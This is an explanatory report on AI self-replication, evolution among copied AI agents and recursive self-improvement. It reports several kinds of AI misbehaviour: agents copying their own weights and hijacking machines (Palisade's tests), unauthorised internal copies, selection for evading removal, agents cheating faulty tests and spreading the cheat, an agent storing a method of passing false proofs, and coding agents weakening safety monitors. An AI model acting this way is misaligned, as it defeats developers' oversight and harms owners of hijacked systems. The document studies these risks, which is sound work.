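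A model that runs on a single A100, an older chip, costs only $24 to $48 a day in rent. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At Palisade's prices for H100s, each copy would cost roughly $800 to $1,250 a day. A population of small models could therefore grow on an income too small to keep a few of the largest ones running.

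Despite its findings, METR gave a dedicated threshold for rogue replication a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. These decisions make some sense, because an agent able to survive on its own would probably do well on general tests of autonomy first. But a model could become very good at replication without that alone requiring the company to act.

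### Why release is not the turning point

A developer cannot recall weights that have left its control, even if it never released the model. An agent that can self-replicate could copy its own weights out during training, testing or internal deployment, without anyone stealing them.

An escape before release could be worse than one after it. The model might lack safety filters or have unfinished safety training, and outside defenders would not have had a chance to study it.

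An unreleased model would also have one fewer way to spread. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from its own machine. With an unreleased model, every new copy would have to come from an existing one, so finding all the copies early would stop the spread permanently.

The size of a model's weights makes them harder to copy, but not impossible. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 119 gigabytes of Palisade's largest Qwen model take about 16 minutes to transfer, and 1,000 gigabytes take a little over two hours. A developer's security staff could notice a transfer that large, and they can limit how much data leaves the network.

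The need for chips is a better protection. Few computers outside data centres could run a trillion-weight model, so an escaped copy would have to rent or hijack expensive machines that somebody is probably watching. For now, the models that can spread most easily are small ones whose weights are already public, which supports the experts who worry more about criminals than about escapes. But the protection will weaken if smaller models keep becoming more capable.

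An agent might also install a small public model on outside machines, instead of its own weights, and give it instructions, much as Claude and GPT installed Qwen in Palisade's test. This would not be self-replication, since the copy would be of a different and weaker model, but the harm to the owners of the hijacked machines would be much the same.

Model size and hardware requirements are not obstacles inside the developer's own data centre, which already holds the weights and thousands of suitable chips. An agent with enough access could start unauthorised copies there without sending anything over the internet. METR judged this kind of small rogue deployment plausible inside the leading companies in early 2026. The developer could shut these copies down only if it knew about them.

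## Evolution among self-copying AI systems

The arithmetic of rogue replication assumes that every copy is the same. If copies differ in ways that affect how many further copies each one makes, the makeup of the population can change as well as its size. Biologists call this evolution by natural selection, and it requires no designer or intention.

### The three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies to AI:

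1. Individuals vary.
2. New individuals tend to resemble the ones they came from.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

Variation is the condition for evolution that copied AI systems are least able to meet. Computers copy weight files almost perfectly, and software can detect errors and repeat the copy. When Palisade's agents spread from Canada to India, every copy ran the same weights, so selection had very few differences to act on. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses also lack a source of mutations, although they reproduce at different rates.

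Variation can also enter when somebody fine-tunes a model, by training it a little further on new examples, or merges two models by combining their weights. Two copies with identical weights will also behave differently if they have different memories or instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), researchers evolved the prompts they gave to Claude Sonnet 4.6, not its weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that an agent that keeps changing in such ways may drift from what its developers intended.

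Whether a copy inherits a change depends on where the system stores it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so every later copy has the change. A copy inherits a memory only if the agent also copies the memory file. Unlike animals, AI systems can pass on what they learned during their "lifetime", as HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out.

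Traits can even pass between models through training data that seems unrelated to them. *Darwin's LLMs*, by bturtel, describes a finding by Anthropic researchers that if a model that prefers owls generates plain numbers, a second model trained on those numbers will come to prefer owls too.

Differences in reproduction are the easiest condition for natural selection to meet. A variant that ran on cheaper chips could spread to more machines, and one that attracted less attention would survive longer. The advantage has to be one that copies inherit, which excludes the luck of landing on an unguarded server.

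A population of identical copies can therefore spread without evolving. Agents that change their own memories or weights and pass the changes to their copies could meet all three conditions, but nobody has reported such a population in the wild.

### How quickly a variant could take over

Suppose that a variant makes up 0.1% of a population and reproduces 10% faster per generation than the rest. There is one copy of the variant for every 999 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After *t* generations it is

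(1 ÷ 999) × 1.1ᵗ

The variant makes up half of the population when the ratio reaches 1, which happens at *t* = ln 999 ÷ ln 1.1, or after about 73 generations. It reaches 99% roughly 48 generations later. With an advantage of only 1%, the variant would take about 694 generations to reach half, and with an advantage of 50%, about 17.

Selection can continue for 73 generations only if new copies replace old ones. A population that doubled 73 times would contain about 10²² copies, and the world would run out of computers long before that. The speed of selection therefore depends on how fast copies disappear. Although Palisade's agents made a copy in an hour or less, 73 generations could take longer than the three days this copying time implies.

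Suppose defenders remove 15% of copies a day and ordinary copies exactly replace these losses. A variant that makes new copies 10% faster gains 1.5% a day on the others and takes about 464 days to reach half of the population. A variant that copies at the ordinary rate but is half as likely to be removed gains 7.5% a day and takes about 96 days. The HUN-REN Centre uses this reasoning to warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

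The calculation leaves out chance. In a population of 1,000, a share of 0.1% is a single copy, which might disappear before it reproduces. If the number of successors per copy varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution), with an average of 1 for ordinary copies and 1.1 for the variant, the variant's line dies out about 82% of the time.

### Digital organisms

Researchers have studied evolution in software since at least 1990, when Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray made the copying unreliable to produce mutations, and the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

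Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened. But *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. These parasites were shorter, so they took less computation to copy. Other programs evolved immunity to the parasites, and some evolved to take the parasites' processing time.

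Lehman and colleagues also give a fuller account of Charles Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves whenever they were in his test environment. Ofria first varied the test's inputs to resemble those of the normal environment, which helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could then copy itself faster than its rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

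Random mutations had made some fast copiers pause on the test inputs. Ofria's test did not detect them, so deleting the other fast copiers selected for these. Their descendants inherited both the speed and the pause, and soon outnumbered the rest.

These experiments are good evidence of what selection does once all three conditions hold, but weak evidence that AI models will meet them, because Ray designed Tierra so that its programs could survive errors and evolve. Selection can also eliminate variation. When experimenters let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, the organisms stopped mutating, because most mutations are harmful in the short run.

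### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will shape AI even if no model ever escapes. His argument has four premises:

1. AI agents vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so natural selection applies to them.
2. Competition between companies, and between countries, will weaken human control over which agents spread.
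3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. AI agents will eventually outperform people at almost everything, so selfish agents could take control.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

The first premise is easy to satisfy because Hendrycks counts imitation as inheritance. It also holds for web browsers. Chrome spread because people liked it, and its rivals now copy its features.

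To support the second, he imagines a company whose AI has run its advertising successfully for a year. The company stops checking the AI's work because checking costs money, and its competitors have to do the same to keep up.

"Selfish" in the third premise describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more and attract more customers. A company is also less likely to switch off an agent that its daily operations depend on. Animals evolve to help their relatives, or others who may return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people from AI systems that were unrelated to them and no longer needed them.

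The fourth premise looks much stronger than it did in 2023. The argument's main weakness is a mismatch between the first and third premises. Boudry and Friederich point out that the first is true only if "natural selection" includes selection by people, while the evidence for the third comes mostly from wild animals, whose breeding nobody controls.

### Who does the selecting

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. The company can also end a line of models, as it did in July when it stopped work on the models derived from its prototype. A domesticated system may still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, but people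 would have chosen that trait.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, copies compete in an open environment and nobody chooses between them. Nearly all AI development today is breeding, including systems in which agents rewrite their own code, because people still set the tests that determine which versions survive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes that people will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power.

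Müller and his co-authors do not find this very reassuring, because breeding animals for milk or wool did not affect farmers' ability to control them, but breeding AI for intelligence might affect developers' ability to control it. Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is poor because a chess program can only choose moves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had tools and a network connection, and their skill made them harder to contain.

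The two sides also disagree about models with openly published weights, which thousands of people can modify and copy. Müller and his co-authors think this resembles an ecosystem. Boudry compares it to the history of dog breeding, in which thousands of people wanted different things, and argues that such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. He is probably right about the overall trend, but some of the people modifying these models are criminals, who have a strong reason to select for models that evade detection.

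Even a careful breeder can select for the wrong trait. Ofria controlled which organisms reproduced but still bred organisms that passed his test without having the property he wanted. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the related point that developers may miss a rare but catastrophic failure because they judge a complex system by its behaviour.

Boudry and Friederich answer that deception could evolve only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. New models also appear slowly. At four a year, 73 generations would take about 18 years. But reinforcement learning constantly selects among behaviours while a single model is being trained, and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating. Ofria's problem is therefore more likely to arise within a training run than through competition between finished models.

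Boudry agrees that AI systems could become selfish and very hard to eradicate if they began to reproduce without supervision, and he expects this to happen eventually. He thinks the result would be a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, which neither side has permanently won. Müller and colleagues argue that governments should act before the danger is certain when the possible damage includes the collapse of society. They cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as a sign that the danger is close, but accept that the copying in those experiments did not result from evolution.

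For now, exact copying and human choice keep evolution among AI systems weak. Human choice would stop mattering once copies escaped. Exact copying would still slow evolution, but less for agents that change their own memories and pass them on. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that risk assessments examine the whole system around a model for signs that it could evolve. This seems sensible because testing only the weights would miss differences in memory.

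### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can also spread without copying of models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

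Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated if they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Having an AI reviewer reject nearly all cheats only partly protected against this, as 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

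Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

This is strong evidence that agents can pass on bad behaviour, but it does not show evolution. The agents' weights never changed, and cheating agents did not produce more copies of themselves than honest ones. The behaviour also did not persist well. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

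One could instead treat the cheat as the thing that reproduces, since Hendrycks allows inheritance by imitation. Some versions spread better than others, with 48 of 84 agents copying a cheat written by another agent but only 11 of 84 copying one written by the experimenters. But to show that cheats evolve, an experiment would have to follow them over many rounds and find that later versions spread better than earlier ones.

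A method of cheating could last longer if agents could store it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found how to get false proofs past an automatic checker and saved the method in its memory for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. If a developer trained its next model on a library like that, the model might learn the habit, and every copy of its weights would then have it too. Vaid considers it an open question whether such training would cause lasting misbehaviour.

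## Recursive self-improvement: what counts and how far it has gone

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems deliberately design their own successors, unlike in natural selection, which can change AI systems without anyone designing the changes. People also use the term "recursive self-improvement" for much less than AI systems designing their successors, so whether it has already begun depends largely on the definition.

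### What people mean by the term

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

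Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives a less demanding definition: an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Such a system would have to be very good at AI development, but it could be bad at law or history. Read literally, the definition does not even require the successor to be better, although Anthropic clearly had continuous improvement in mind. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and might never do so.

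The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement covers any AI help with AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes it as "a process in which AI helps speed development of later AI systems". By that definition, it began as soon as code-completion tools gave programmers at AI companies useful suggestions. OpenAI distinguishes "full" recursive self-improvement from progress towards it, but the company used the abbreviation RSI so freely in September that Willison called the term OpenAI's "new AGI".

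In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) asks what should count as self-improvement under regulation. A rule based on the loosest definition would cover autocomplete, while one based on Good's definition would apply only once a machine could already outperform everyone.

### From code completion to a closed loop

Improving a model involves deciding what to try, writing the code, running the experiments, interpreting the results and choosing which changes go into the next model. AI can take over some of these jobs without the others, so there are several degrees of automation.

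| Degree | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Suggests a line or a short piece of code | Nearly everything |
| Delegated coding | Writes, runs and corrects a whole change | Describe the change and review it |
| Delegated experiments | Tries many changes to reach a fixed target | Choose the target and how to measure it |
| Delegated projects | Proposes ideas, designs experiments and interprets them | Choose the question and judge the answer |
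| Closed loop | Proposes, builds, tests and adopts changes to its successor | Supply chips and electricity, and perhaps watch |

Anthropic's staff wrote their own code until about 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. They now hand agents hours of work at a time, and those agents delegate some of it to other agents.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system belongs around the middle of the table. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

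One case from July came closer to a closed loop. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the post-training (the training that follows pretraining) of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Luna is not Sol's successor, and people decided to build it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI left Sol's contribution out of Luna's 81-page system card, so outsiders have little information about what Sol did.

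### When approval stops being a check

At every degree except the last, a person can refuse a change. This protects nobody unless the person can tell which changes to refuse.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Suppose a reviewer used to read 500 lines an hour, or about seven seconds a line. With eight times as much code and no more time, the reviewer would have less than a second a line. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. This is good in one respect, because code waiting for review has not yet been merged unread, but there is a danger in how a company clears the backlog.

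Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it is merged. When the company tested this on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Claude is therefore useful alongside human review but would be a poor replacement for it. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. AI-written changes can also affect the systems that monitor AI. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

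Human approval stops being a real check when the reviewer's only evidence comes from the system under review. This is the case if an AI writes a code change, its tests and a summary, and the reviewer reads only the summary before approving it. It could happen with ordinary delegated coding, long before anyone fully automates recursive self-improvement.

Conversely, people could keep real control of a highly automated process by making a few large decisions themselves, such as whether to start a training run or give a new model access to the company's systems, and basing them on tests that the AI did not write. OpenAI says its staff still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A company could also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding deliberately flawed changes to the review queue and counting how many they catch.

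### A small program that rewrites itself

Researchers have already built closed loops on a small scale. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead.

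A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which supplies the model's tools and instructions and passes information to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites this surrounding program. It starts with one simple agent, which has a command line and a tool for editing files, and then repeats the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
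2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at a coding test and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives its proposal back as a programming task and builds the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding problems, starting with ten. Promising agents get more.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

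Weak agents stay in the archive because one of them may contain an idea that pays off several generations later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from open-source projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a form of peer review.

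Higher scores alone would not show that the improvement was recursive, because one competent programmer could have added all these features. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version improved less, which suggests that the later agents had become better at making improvements as well as at fixing bugs. A version without the archive also did worse.

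Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the rewriting, and its weights never changed, so the agents improved only through changes to the code around the model. The agents could not alter the tests or the procedure for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents might rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out because of the cost and complexity.

That step would be much harder than the ones they took. A coding agent can try ten problems quickly, but a frontier model takes weeks or months to train, so a system could not feasibly produce 80 versions to see which worked. The experiment also relies on self-improvement being a coding task, so that a better coder is better at improving itself. Training a frontier model involves judgements that a coding test does not measure.

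Later systems have relaxed some of the other limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit their own self-modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task.

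### Code written by AI

The most widely quoted figure on AI's role in AI research is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

This measures who writes the code. The share could reach 100% without research becoming any faster, for instance if engineers spent all the time they saved on checking. The amount of code is not a much better measure, because AI may use more lines for the same job, and because people start doing jobs that were not worth their time before. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful,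 but nobody would otherwise have spent four years on them. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Writing code is also only part of research. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, limits how much research speeds up when only the coding gets faster. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. If coding is a fifth of the work, the factor is about 1.2. Even instant coding would only double the speed in the first case.

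Asking researchers about their overall output would avoid this problem if their answers were reliable. In March, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

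### Research tasks inside the companies

Anthropic also tests its models directly on research tasks. In one test, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup was about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they do not mean that Claude could speed up a real training run 52 times. The test is good evidence about one skill, reaching a target that somebody else has set.

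In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

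Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These percentages overstate the models' judgement relative to the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the second Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

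Anthropic's later data track how far AI has taken over the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead this research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, but it also implies that people still led the research in autumn 2026.

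OpenAI measures how much work its researchers delegate to agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, though this figure includes wasted effort. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

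In November, a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave newer estimates of how often agents succeeded unaided. EconoTimes lists the main ones. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

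This is a closer measure of research progress than lines of code, since each task is something a researcher wanted done. However, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate will rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers have learned which tasks agents can handle, and it will understate improvement if they are delegating harder tasks. Success on single tasks is also weak evidence of success on whole projects. An agent with an independent 46% chance of completing each task without help would complete a five-task project without help about 2% of the time.

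### Whether the models are improving faster

If AI is speeding up AI research, better models should arrive sooner. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, looking for signs of this speedup. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central result that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

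The index measures how fast models improve at well-specified tasks, whatever the cause. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

The writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, possibly because it benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025,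 but it thinks AI explains most of the current acceleration.

Outsiders will struggle to judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could say when its findings depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement on the central question of cause.

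The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

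METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the factor-of-two line. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data cannot settle whether it has, and the answer depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

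### OpenAI's pretraining data

Another possible sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

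In November, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

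Loss is useful because it is the same measurement for every model over several years, but it shows only that pretraining improved, not who or what improved it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released its human researchers' accumulated work all at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March in similar terms. This is a good explanation of a sudden change in early 2026. A few more months of data would help test it, because a backlog eventually runs out.

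Loss also does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents Anthropic's own loss curve. Much of what makes a model a good researcher comes from that later phase of training. Broader measures of ability do not show the same sudden break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without a matching jump in its test scores.

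### Original research

The results are less impressive when agents have to produce something new. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most tests give an agent a fixed measure to improve, so they don't assess whether it can choose hypotheses or recognise that an approach has failed. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted a few. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewing is inconsistent. Two committees judging the same papers for the AI conference NeurIPS disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

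Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had the judgement needed for a whole research project. They gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, which the agents could not look up. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, computing power for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' work and rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

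The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers. They tested the ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, decided the ideas failed, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

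Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures were clear, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one of the projects with it. Prime Intellect, a company that tests agents on AI research, likewise found that none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, although some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others.

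These failures are compatible with the success of Anthropic's agents in the experiment on supervising stronger models, where the agents had a definite target because people had written the scoring rules. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble deciding what would count as a good answer, and responded poorly when they didn't have one. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, which should show whether this kind of judgement is improving as quickly as the agents' other abilities.

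## Whether self-improvement would outrun human oversight

People who worry about recursive self-improvement usually claim that progress would accelerate once AI systems did the research, and that humans would lose the ability to check the results. Either claim could be true without the other. Steady progress could still be too fast for anyone to follow, and a company could keep control of an accelerating process by pausing it while people checked the results.

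### A simple model of acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Better software then lets them do more research, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI, or more capable ones. But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger.

Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. If *r* is 1.2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for quality to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work is now twice as good and gets through twice as much of it each day. The next doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long, which is 11% less. In general, each doubling takes

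2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer.

An AI that is twice as good may not get twice as much research done, because experiments also need chips. If research effort grows only as quality to the power *a*, each doubling of quality multiplies daily research by 2^a, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.2 and *a* = 0.5, that is 26% longer. Progress would then accelerate only if *r* were above 1/*a*, which is 2.

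The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | *a* | Each doubling takes | Length of the tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 11% less time | 0.35 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 26% more time | 8 months | 35 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 35% more time | 14 months | 54 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. Real software must have some limit, so progress in a realistic model has to slow down eventually. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) let *r* fall as software approaches its limit, which they guess is 6 to 16 factors of ten away.

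They also assume that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and that a shortage of chips holds them back. With their middle assumptions and *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last at first. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends heavily on these other assumptions.

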